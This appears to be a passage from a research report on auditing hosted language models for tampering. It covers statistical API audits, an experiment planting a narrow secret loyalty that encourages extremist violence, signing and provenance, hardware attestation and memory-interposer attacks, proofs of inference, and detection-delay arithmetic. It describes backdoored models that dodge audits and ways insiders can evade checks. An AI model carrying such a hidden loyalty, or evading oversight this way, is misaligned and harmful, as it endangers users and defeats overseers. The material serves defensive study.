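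Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed an audit that looks like normal use in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). The auditor sends each prompt to the service only once and can choose prompts that real users might write. The auditor also runs the same prompt many times, typically 100, on their own reference model. They then score every answer by how unusual its tokens are according to the reference model, and see where the service's answer ranks among the reference answers.

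If the hosted model's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 reference answers, its position is 0.73. When the two models are the same, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. A model that gives more unusual answers would produce too many values near 1. With the same number of requests, Zhu and colleagues detected quantised, fine-tuned and replaced models more reliably than with the MMD test, including when the host mixed its answers. Their method requires the original weights, so it can't be used on a closed model.

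Later work looks for smaller or less visible substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026) is a text-only audit to detect hosts that replace a small share of answers, described in the paper as the hard case that matters economically. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an agent's choice of tools instead of its wording. Many people use a model only through a finished product, where they can't set the temperature or see probabilities. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify the model in that situation from summaries of its reasoning.

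### Watching one token

Log probabilities carry much more information than text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this several times and compare the averages with earlier ones:

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the earlier sample, bᵢ is its average in the later one, and n is the number of different tokens observed. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

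This works because most changes to a model affect nearly all its weights, so even a meaningless prompt gets a slightly different response. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Across 290 altered versions of five small models, it had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a service hourly for a year would cost $0.14 with this method and $146 with the MMD test. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning.

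Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. Fireworks' 14 endpoints showed nine likely changes, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year, while the 71 at Chutes showed 11, or about 0.8. The paper names insiders as one possible source of malicious changes, but its method does not distinguish malicious changes from routine updates. A customer whose test flags a change still has to ask the host what happened.

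The host can also block the method by not returning log probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large API router, returned them. A host that recognised the test prompt, the letter "x", could return saved values from the original model. An auditor could respond by varying the prompt, since the choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy.

Some backdoors might not affect the response to "x". An altered chat template changes only prompts that contain its trigger, and the dormant neurons that Zeng and colleagues used barely activate on ordinary text. The benchmark behind these results covered fine-tuning, deleted weights and random noise, but no deliberate backdoors.

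### Innocent reasons for a difference

An honest host can fail these tests because computers round the results of their calculations, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant figures gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it first adds the two 0.4s and then adds the resulting 0.8 to 100. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests in the batch can slightly change the numbers behind an answer. Successive requests may also go to different processors.

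These differences can eventually change the text. Cai and colleagues compared several services with their own copies of two open models, setting the temperature to zero so that the output should have been the same every time. The outputs never matched exactly across 100 prompts, so a customer who treated any mismatch as tampering would have accused every service in the comparison.

Settings cause larger differences. A host may choose its own temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* points out that an audit against one reference set-up will misclassify such choices as substitution. Quantisation is harder to classify. It may be an ordinary way to reduce costs, but a customer who paid for the full-precision model has not received it.

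*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its own audit made this mistake. The audit estimates what share of answers came from another model. In each test below, every answer came from the changed set-up:

| What the host changed | Estimated share of substituted answers | Tests in which the audit raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, slightly | 4% | 8% |
| Temperature, to a much higher value | 11% | 30% |
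| Temperature, to zero | 30% | 60% |
| How long the model reasons | 14% | 61% |
| The model itself | 53% | 78% |

Changing how long the same model reasons set off the alarm almost as often as replacing the model, though the paper emphasises the contrast between the first and last rows. The estimated share separates a change in reasoning length from a replacement better than the alarm does, but it was far too low for the real replacement, where the correct figure was 100%.

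An auditor can remove some of this uncertainty if the host cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts statistical tests with checks in which the host and the auditor use the same random seed, so the auditor can compare individual tokens. Cryptographic and hardware checks provide stronger assurance, but they also require the host's cooperation.

### Tampering that appears only under certain conditions

These tests are much less likely to reveal a backdoor that affects very few answers. The MMD is an average over the audit's prompts, and a prompt that doesn't activate the backdoor adds nothing to that average. If none of the 25 prompts activates the backdoor, collecting more answers to the same prompts won't reveal it.

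A secret loyalty can be even harder to test for, because it may have no fixed trigger phrase. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first experimental models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to favour a politician whom the paper doesn't name. If a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

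The training data was about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, the user met the condition and the model encouraged them. In others, the user supported the same politician without being extreme, or was extreme on behalf of a different politician, and the model refused. The training also penalised the model for departing from the original model's answers to ordinary requests.

In all three models, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user wasn't extreme and at most 1% of conversations about another politician. On ordinary requests, the KL divergence from the original was below 0.006, so a test based on everyday prompts would have had very little to detect.

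The refusals in the training data kept the behaviour so narrow. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them also encouraged extremism in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mainly those who resembled the favoured one. Lamerton and Roger think the true figure may be nearer 13%, because the language model used to grade the conversations produced some false positives.

### What the audits found

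Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting a model to reveal its loyalty:

- asking about it directly;
- writing the beginning of a confession and letting the model continue;
- doing the same in what looked like the model's private notes;
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continued a piece of text about an assistant with a secret loyalty;
- starting a conversation and letting the model write both sides.

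Each method produced 30 responses per model at every level of knowledge. Some of these methods need more control than many hosted services allow, so an ordinary customer would have fewer options. The study also ran 20 conversations for each model and level using Petri, a tool in which an AI agent holds test conversations with a model.

The auditors' knowledge ranged from almost nothing to a full description of the loyalty. The table gives the results for the three main models:

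| What the auditor knew | Responses from the five methods that revealed the loyalty | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| The condition that activates this one | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| The politician, but not the condition | 3.3% to 6.0% | Scores close to those of untampered models |
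| Both | 4.7% to 16.7% | Loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations |

Knowing whom the model served helped testers more than knowing when it would act. Direct questions succeeded 10% to 17% of the time when testers knew the politician's name, and never when they didn't.

The Petri result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the smallest untampered model also gave replies that seemed loyal in 70% of its conversations. Small models sometimes comply with extreme requests from anyone, so an auditor who found such a reply could easily mistake an untampered model for a tampered one.

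Repeating the test with other politicians helps to separate the two. When the researchers did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, using the five methods and full knowledge of the condition, 18% of responses revealed loyalty to the real beneficiary, compared with 4% to 8% for each of four other politicians. This comparison can confirm a suspicion, but searching without one takes many conversations. An auditor with 100 possible beneficiaries and 50 possible conditions would need 100,000 conversations to run 20 for each combination.

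Detection rates were low partly because the behaviour was fragile. Even with full knowledge, Petri triggered it less often than the researchers' own test conversations did. The researchers think a well-resourced attacker with better training data could make the behaviour more reliable. That would make the model more dangerous, but might also give an auditor more chances to see the behaviour.

### Diluting the poisoned data

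The poisoned conversations made up about 65% of the original training mix, which anyone who looked at the data would notice. Lamerton and Roger therefore trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on mixes of poisoned and ordinary conversations, with much smaller poisoned shares. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mix were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

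| Poisoned share | Loyalty appeared when the condition was met | Revealed by the five methods, with the politician known | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0.7% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 0.7% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

Dilution didn't remove the loyalty, and the differences between the three rates are small enough to be chance. But the researchers diluted the poison by adding ordinary data, while the model saw poisoned examples roughly the same number of times. So the results show that an attacker can hide the same amount of poison in a larger dataset, but not whether a smaller amount would work.

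Petri did no better. Across all five levels of knowledge, the loyalty appeared in three of 100 conversations with the 6.25% model and in none with the other two models.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model, though the counts are tiny. A random sample of 100 conversations from the most diluted mix should contain about three poisoned ones, and the monitor gave one of them its highest rating. A developer could start investigating from that conversation. But a customer of a hosted model never sees the training data, and *Phantom Transfer* has shown that an attacker can write poisoned examples that look harmless.

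### The case that the threat is addressable

The ICML position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that secret loyalties have a weakness other hidden goals lack, because they have to benefit someone in particular. Defenders can list the governments, companies and executives with the means and motive to corrupt a model, and test whether it treats any of them differently from similar ones. For example, an auditor could ask for advice on the same contract many times and change only the supplier's name.

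Someone with access to the weights could look for the same favouritism in the model's internal activity. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that special treatment of a person or company may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about them. A narrow loyalty tied to a trigger may also leave fewer traces than a broad one.

Grok 4 has been cited as an example of what undisclosed favouritism might look like in a real product. In July 2025, it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

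Kwon and colleagues, who don't claim to have a working defence, propose building more test models and trying existing detection methods on them. Some of these models would judge for themselves when and how to help their beneficiary. They also want research into which attacks are practical, how to remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger, and whether the monitoring systems are trustworthy. On the last point, they cite a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's inputs or outputs. An insider who can alter the main model may be able to alter its monitor too, so Kwon and colleagues advise governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the models they evaluate.

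## Signatures, attestation and proofs of which model is running

A customer can run statistical tests without the host's help, but these tests can show only that the model's answers differ from what the customer expected. If the publisher and host cooperate, they can supply stronger evidence about the files and about the computation behind each reply. This evidence links the published checkpoint to the running model through several steps, and different insiders can compromise different steps.

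### Digests

SHA-256, a common hash function, computes a 256-bit digest for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. If a checkpoint's digest matches the expected value, the checkpoint is identical to the expected file.

The expected digest has to come from someone other than the broker, who could publish a matching digest beside an altered file. A digest from the developer's own website would reveal the broker's tampering, but not tampering by an employee of the developer who altered the checkpoint before anyone calculated the digest, or who can edit the website.

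### Signatures

A digital signature lets users check a file without trusting the page that displays its digest. The publisher signs the digest with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A hub that alters the file can calculate a new digest but can't sign it with the publisher's key.

Most models consist of several files, so a signature on the weights alone would leave the tokenizer and chat template open to changes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a format, OpenSSF Model Signing, that covers all of these files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signer lists every file with its digest and then signs the list. The user's software recalculates each digest and compares it with the list. It should also reject unlisted files, because otherwise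 an attacker could add one. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends in its guide *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) checking again just before the model loads, because someone could alter the file after the download.

A thief who copies a publisher's long-lived key can sign anything in the publisher's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, uses temporary certificates instead. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the developer or the training software proves its identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, so users can still check them after the certificate expires.

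According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, three months before OpenSSF formally announced the signing format. NVIDIA made signing part of its publishing process, so it doesn't depend on each team remembering to do it. Google, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft all contributed to the format, but that doesn't mean they sign their own models. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) also names Google's Kaggle as an adopter, but describes the work as a prototype and an experiment.

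In the Kaggle prototype, the hub signs each model during upload, under the uploader's identity. This saves effort, but the signature covers whatever Kaggle received. Someone who uploaded a backdoored model from a stolen account would get a valid signature, and so might a hub employee who could change the file before signing.

### When the signer is the insider

Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only if users check the signature and know whose it should be. CoSAI claims that signing eliminates this risk completely, but Mithril Security could have signed its altered GPT-J-6B as "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI, and the signature would have been valid for that name.

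A signature also doesn't establish that the signer is honest. If an authorised employee signs a backdoored checkpoint, the checkpoint passes verification like any other. Tanveer distinguishes authenticating a model's source from establishing its behaviour, and compares the danger with the xz-utils incident of 2024, in which an attacker spent about two years gaining the trust of a software project's maintainers before planting a backdoor in the software.

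The public log can help the company catch some of these employees. Sigstore presents it as a safeguard against a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had signed it. The log records each signing but can't prevent it, so a company that signed five models this month and finds six entries knows something is wrong. Someone must compare the entries with the approved releases for this to work. The check also misses an employee who alters the checkpoint before one of the five planned signings, because the number of entries is still correct.

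As a partial remedy, CoSAI recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. If the digest changes between the two signatures, someone has to explain why.

### Signed weights, unsigned copies

Quantising a model changes every file that contains weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The user of a GGUF file could repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the results, but honest converters don't always produce the same file. In one pilot, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found three different outputs that an honest converter could have produced, depending on how the software was built. The published file matched none of them, but this doesn't prove tampering because the publisher's exact set-up was unknown.

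The paper traces much of the problem to how processors round when they combine a multiplication with an addition. One compiler setting made the output identical on all the platforms tested, with almost no loss of quality. As of September 2026, however, the developers of llama.cpp, the main program for making GGUF files, had not made it the default. The paper also recommends that the converter sign a record of the original weights, the software build, the settings for each part of the model and the data used to decide which weights matter most. Anyone could then repeat the conversion to check the record.

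A user who finds a full repeat too expensive could check a random sample. If the file has N pieces, the broker altered m of them and the user checks k, the chance of missing them all is at most

e^(−km/N)

If a broker alters 10 of 1,000 pieces, checking 300 pieces misses the tampering at most 5% of the time. If the broker alters only one piece, the same check misses it 70% of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at catching wholesale changes than the tiny edits that are enough for a backdoor.

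### Records of how a model was made

A provenance record is a signed statement that a particular process produced the model from particular inputs, which a signature on the finished file doesn't show. The record can include the digests of the training data and code. Google (2023) proposed using SLSA, a framework for such records in ordinary software, for machine learning models.

Suppose a training service records that dataset D and code C produced checkpoint M, identifying each by its digest. If an employee later swaps M for another checkpoint, the new digest won't appear in the record. If someone discovers poisoned documents in D, the company can also find every other model it trained on them. But the record can't show that D was harmless, because a dataset with 250 poisoned documents has a valid digest too.

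The weak point is whoever runs the training service, because the service writes the record. Banerjee and Aarne explain that a training run has no stable digest to check against while the weights are changing, and that auditors can't normally repeat the run exactly. A full history would need the weights, data, random seeds and other values at every step. Saving only the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, at 16 GB per step, would take 1.6 million GB over 100,000 steps. Banerjee and Aarne consider training runs that auditors can reproduce exactly a promising research direction.

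Cryptographers are trying to prove that training happened as claimed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that produces a proof for each step of LoRA fine-tuning, tying that step to the declared data. In the faster set-up, each step's proof takes 16.8 seconds to produce, so 10,000 steps would take almost two days. A laptop can check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies that the finished checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chose, rather than proving each training step. This takes less than a minute for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but a backdoored model could still pass.

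### Attestation of a running model

None of this evidence shows that a host loaded the file it received. Attestation aims to fill that gap with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its memory separate from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. Christer and Rezabek (2024) compare three versions, Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which differ in what they protect and measure but share the same basic procedure:

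1. The customer sends a fresh random number, n.
2. The processor calculates a digest, m, of the software that it loaded.
3. It signs m and n together with a key that depends on a secret inside the chip.
4. The customer checks that the manufacturer vouches for the key, that n is the number they sent, and that m matches the approved software.

The random number stops the host from reusing an old report. For language models, NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protection to the GPU, which produces its own report. The customer then has to check both reports and confirm that they come from the same machine.

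An attestation report covers only what its designers chose to measure. Servers often load the weights after the protected program starts, so that program has to calculate their digest and add it to the report. It has to do the same for the system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne recommend comparing the served model with a reference digest at regular intervals, ideally through a hardware-protected channel. A release engineer can still defeat the check without touching the hardware by adding an altered model's digest to the approved list.

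### Attacks by someone with the machine in hand

Two groups of researchers broke these protections in 2025 with interposers, small devices that sit between a processor and its memory. Such attacks matter here because the customer wants protection from the host, which has physical access to the machine.

The first attack, Battering RAM, used a device that cost less than 50 euros. The device behaves normally while the computer starts, so it passes the checks. The attacker can then flip a switch to make it redirect protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls (researchers' statement, quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). This lets the attacker corrupt the protected data or replace it with an older version. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, says that data-centre maintenance staff are among those who could do this and that the attack leaves no trace.

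WireTap, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, only observes memory. The processor encrypts what it stores, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so anyone who has learned what a ciphertext stands for can recognise that data when it appears there again. The researchers built a dictionary of these matches and used it to recover secrets, including the keys that sign attestation reports.

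Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap team then extended its attack to the newer DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that they built their interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They took a signing key from a fully up-to-date Intel machine and used it to forge reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack took about 15 minutes and that a report full of meaningless measurements still received Intel's highest trust rating.

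Interposers connect to a server's main memory, so they don't reach the GPU's own memory, where most of a large model's weights sit. TEE.fail gets around this limit without breaking into the GPU. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check with a report from a different computer, then ran their own work without protection. One of the applications they broke was an interface for a language model. A host could use the same method to run an altered model while customers received a valid report about the approved one.

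The attacker needs brief physical access and control of the operating system, and a host's staff may well have both between them. With one stolen key, the attacker can then sign false reports about any machine. Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks as outside what their products promise to stop, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel says that an optional mode on its newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but *TEE.fail* (2025) lists those processors among the ones affected by the later attack. Chuang and colleagues expect the problem to last, since Intel has told them it can't fix the encryption with an update.

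Customers can refuse reports from any processor that isn't on a list of machines in secure buildings. That would limit what a thief could do with a stolen key, but they would again have to trust the host to control who enters the building, and TEEs were supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

### Proving a reply

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the chip. The host first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes them in the way a digest fixes a file. For each request, it then proves that

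y = F(W, x, r)

where W is the committed weights, x the prompt, r a random seed that the host did not choose, y the reply, and F the exact procedure for running the model. The customer checks the proof against the commitment and doesn't need the weights.

Running a language model mostly means calculating enormous sums, and many systems prove these with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the host claims that 2, 3, 1 and 6 add up to 12, and arranges them in two rows:

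| | First column | Second column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The host sends the line through the two totals, 5 + 2t. The customer checks that the line's values at t = 0 and t = 1, which are 5 and 7, add up to 12. It then picks a random t, say 3, where the line gives 11. Extending each column in the same way gives −1 for the first and 12 for the second, so the host now has to show that −1 and 12 add up to 11. This round reduces the four numbers to two, and another round leaves one, which the customer compares with the commitment.

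If the host had claimed a total of 13, it would have needed a different line. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random t almost certainly leaves the host with another false claim to defend, and its last false claim won't match the commitment. A sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. For steps that aren't sums, such as a neuron's activation, the host proves that each result appears in a fixed table of correct answers.

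*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) used this approach on Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. One workstation GPU proved a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Some of the older systems took close to 15 minutes for a model less than half that size.

To prove which model is running, the host has to serve an integer version of it, because the proof needs exact whole numbers and rounding varies on ordinary servers. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. Its perplexity was 8.3% higher, though integer versions of two related models scored within two points of the originals on standard tests.

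The proof is also not zero-knowledge, so it reveals some information about the computation. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. This doesn't matter for an open model, and anyone can recalculate the commitment from the published checkpoint, so a customer can link a reply back to the file the developer signed.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it has proved results for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, but by default each proof checks only one token of output. Customers of a closed model also can't tell whether the host's commitment matches the weights the developer approved. If an insider changes the weights before the host publishes the commitment, every reply still gets a valid proof.

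*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove what production servers run, without using the special integer version. Its commitment includes the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. To allow for rounding, the method lets a small share of calculations and tokens break the rules. If the limit for tokens were 0.5%, a host could change four tokens in a reply of 1,000, which may be enough to make a coding agent install a different software package. *FlashProve-Next* argues that faking an acceptable record would cost at least as much as running the model honestly. That should deter a host who wants to save money, but not an insider with other motives.

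### Recomputing a sample

An auditor can use much less computation by checking only a sample of replies, running the same requests on a trusted copy of the model and comparing the results. *DiFR* does this for open models by setting the temperature to zero, and can detect quantisation and some faults in the server software. If the host shares its random seeds, the auditor can check ordinary replies too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that such a comparison detects 4-bit quantisation with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens.

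Another method, TOPLOC, has the host save a short fingerprint of the model's internal activity with each reply. The auditor runs the reply through a trusted copy of the model and compares fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that this can reveal a change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, but needs the host's cooperation. A matching fingerprint also doesn't prove that the model wrote the reply, because a dishonest host could write any reply it liked, run that text through the real model afterwards and submit the resulting fingerprint.

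In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, and the customer checks only the neurons along a sampled path through the network. This is extremely fast, but the check would probably miss tampering if the path didn't include the few neurons an attacker had edited. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Its tests used changes far larger than a typical backdoor: replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with one of 8 billion, a 32-billion-parameter model with one of 14 billion, and 16-bit weights with 8-bit ones.

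*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) warns that published performance figures aren't directly comparable, because the hardware, security levels and input lengths differ. The table gives some of the latest figures.

| Method | Model | Work for the host | Work for the checker | Reported error or main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB proof, 19 s | False proof accepted with a chance of about 1 in 10³¹ |
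| FlashProve, as reported by Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7B | About 9 s per 1,024-token input, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB proof | Checks one output token by default |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 s | 183 kB proof, 2.36 s | Doesn't fix the exact arithmetic of the served model |
| Lightweight sampled proof | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 ms to commit | 3.4 MB proof, 0.012 s | Checks only part of the calculation |
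| *zkLLMPoT* training certificate | 1.1B to 1.5B | 41 to 59 s | 17 to 20 MiB proof, under 0.5 s | Certifies a score, not the absence of a backdoor |
| Replay with shared seeds | Any model the auditor can run | Almost none | Running the model again | AUROC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantisation |

Xia and colleagues also list a claim by the company Attestable that it can prove 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one GPU. The figure comes from the company's blog, and no independent researchers have reviewed it.

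### Three changes, followed through the checks

Suppose a bank uses an open model as a coding assistant and pays an outside company to host it. The model's developer has signed the checkpoint, and the bank has approved a system prompt and a version of the server software. Three of the host's employees then each change one thing.

A storage administrator replaces the checkpoint with one that adds security flaws to code when a rare phrase appears. An engineer adds a sentence to the system prompt that recommends a software package he controls. A server administrator alters the runtime so that it inserts the name of that package into finished replies.

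| Check | Altered checkpoint | Altered system prompt | Altered runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest or signature | Caught, if someone checks the file that loads | Missed | Missed |
| Provenance record | Caught, because the record has a different digest | Missed | Missed, unless the server software has its own record |
| Attestation | Caught, if the report includes the weights | Caught, if the report includes the prompt | Caught, if the report covers the altered code |
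| Activity fingerprint | Probably missed without the trigger | Caught on most requests | Missed, if the host makes a new fingerprint for the altered reply |
| Replay with shared seeds | Missed without the trigger | Caught when it changes a sampled reply | Caught when it changes a sampled reply |
| Proof of every reply | Caught, even without the trigger | Caught, if the proof covers the approved prompt | Caught |

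Replay and proof differ most in the case of the checkpoint. A replayed sample probably won't contain the rare phrase, whereas a proof fails on the first request, whatever the bank asks, because the weights don't match the commitment. Checking the developer's signature would also expose the change with almost no effort, but the bank never sees the file, so it depends on the host to run the check and report the result honestly.

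The system prompt isn't part of the signed model, so a host can pass every check on the weights while giving the model different instructions. The bank has to insist that the attestation report or the proof includes the exact prompt. If the host keeps its prompt secret, the bank can still ask for a commitment to it. The commitment would reveal later edits, but not a bad instruction that was there from the start.

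Attestation is best suited to detecting an altered runtime, since the bank can compare the digest of the server software with the approved version. But an attacker who can alter the runtime is also the most likely to have the access that TEE.fail requires. If the administrator can forge the attestation report, only replay or a proof of each reply would catch the change.

All of these results assume that the bank's reference comes from an untampered model. If one of the developer's employees had planted the backdoor during training, the digest, signature, attestation report and proof would all match the tampered model. The developer's best chance of catching it would be before release, by having a second person approve the training data or by scanning the finished model's behaviour.

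## How long tampering can go unnoticed

Tampering that passes every check on the file and the server goes undetected until someone notices the model behaving oddly and works out why. Detection delay is the time from a change taking effect to someone recognising it as tampering. The time to the first odd answer is usually shorter, and the time until the change is removed is usually longer.

Suppose an insider alters the weights of a shop's chatbot on 1 March so that it favours one brand of kettle. A customer complains on 4 March, but the support team assumes the model has made an ordinary mistake. On 10 April an engineer discovers the unauthorised edit, and by 15 April every server has the correct weights again. The detection delay is the time from the edit to its discovery, which is 40 days. The first symptom appeared 3 days after the edit, and removal was complete after 45.

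A tampered model can also be replaced before anyone discovers the tampering. If the shop had switched to a newer model in late March, it would have stopped using the altered weights, and perhaps nobody would ever have learned about the edit.

### The arithmetic of random tests

Imagine that a company runs k tests a day on its model. Each has the same chance q of revealing the change, and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next. The first hit takes 1/q tests on average, so the expected delay in days is about

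1/(kq)

The chance that n tests all miss the change is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/q, so the company needs about 3/q tests for a 95% chance of at least one hit. At 1,000 tests a day, the results are:

| Chance that one test reveals the change | Expected delay | Time for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 days | 0.3 days |
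| 1 in 10,000 | 10 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 days (2.7 years) | 3,000 days (8 years) |
| 1 in 10 million | 10,000 days (27 years) | 30,000 days (82 years) |

A political slant that appears in one answer in a hundred would go unnoticed for a few hours. A backdoor with a rare trigger phrase could go unnoticed for longer than the company exists. Running a million varied tests a day would cut the expected time to find the backdoor to 10 days, but a person or an automated system would have to judge a million answers a day.

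The value of q depends on that judgement as well as on the trigger. Suppose one test in 1,000 contains the trigger, the backdoor then works 90% of the time, and a reviewer recognises the security flaw it adds to the code one time in 20. Then q = 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.000045, and the expected delay at 1,000 tests a day is 22 days. A reviewer who never missed a flaw would reduce the delay to about one day.

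### Where independence fails

Companies often run the same tests repeatedly, because fixed tests make it easy to compare one version of a model with the next. If the questions don't contain the trigger, repeating them is unlikely to expose the tampering. Tanveer tested the edited Phi-2 with eight fixed prompts. Running them every day for a year would produce the same reassuring result each time and add almost no information after the first day.

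Tests can also share a weakness in grading, such as a language model grader that overlooks the same kind of flaw every time. An insider who can read the test questions can choose a trigger that none of them contains, which makes q zero however large k is.

Even with independent tests, a company rarely knows q, the chance that a single test reveals the change, and averaging its guesses gives a badly misleading estimate of the delay. Suppose it thinks q is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million. The average q is about 1 in 200, which implies a delay of 0.2 days at 1,000 tests a day. But the expected delay is the average of 0.1 days and 10,000 days, or about 5,000 days. The hardest changes to find account for most of that average, so a company can learn little about the expected delay from good results against conspicuous tampering.

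### Checking the digest on a schedule

Comparing the digest of the deployed weights with a trusted value detects tampering regardless of the trigger. If a company checks every T days and the change happens at a random time between checks, the mean delay before detection is T/2 and the longest is T. For the backdoor with an expected delay of 27 years, a weekly check would reduce the average to three and a half days.

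This holds only if the reference value is sound and the check covers the weights that are actually running. Many companies run a model on a large number of servers and might check only some of them. If each check has an independent chance c of including the altered server, the mean delay becomes

T(1/c − 1/2)

because the first check comes after T/2 days on average and each further one adds T. A weekly check of a random tenth of the servers therefore takes an average of 66.5 days to find one altered machine. If the insider changed something outside the check, such as the system prompt or the copy of the weights in memory, c is zero and the delay has no limit.

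An insider who knows that the check runs every Monday at noon can install an altered file on Monday afternoon and restore the original the following Monday morning. Checking at random times makes this much riskier for the insider.

In a blog post on AI integrity, Banerjee suspects that AI developers may be moving too fast to run simple checks for edited weights, even though they already save the records needed. Saving these records does not shorten the time that tampering goes unnoticed if nobody runs the checks.

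### Detection by users

Users try far more inputs than any test team. Let N be the number of conversations a day, f the share that contain the trigger, and r the chance that an affected user both notices the problem and reports it to someone who recognises it as tampering. The expected delay is then

1/(Nfr)

If a model handles a million conversations a day, a backdoor's trigger appears in one in ten million of them, and one in 100 affected users makes a useful report, the backdoor would go unrecognised for 1,000 days on average. It would activate about 100 times in that period. A trigger ten times rarer would extend the delay to 10,000 days, but the number of activations would still be about 100.

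Banerjee describes a similar trade-off. A backdoor that activates in all American software projects would do enormous damage, but he thinks testers might well find it before release. One that activates only on an obscure piece of text is easier to hide but affects only projects containing that text. An attacker can partly avoid this trade-off by planting the text in projects they have already broken into. The backdoor would then activate constantly for the chosen victims but almost never for testers and other users.

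The formula also assumes that one good report is enough to detect tampering, but such reports arrive among complaints about ordinary mistakes. If a company receives about 400 complaints about ordinary mistakes a day, chance typically moves the total by about 20 in either direction. Ten extra complaints caused by tampering would be hard to distinguish from that variation, while 100 would be noticeable.

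### Known cases

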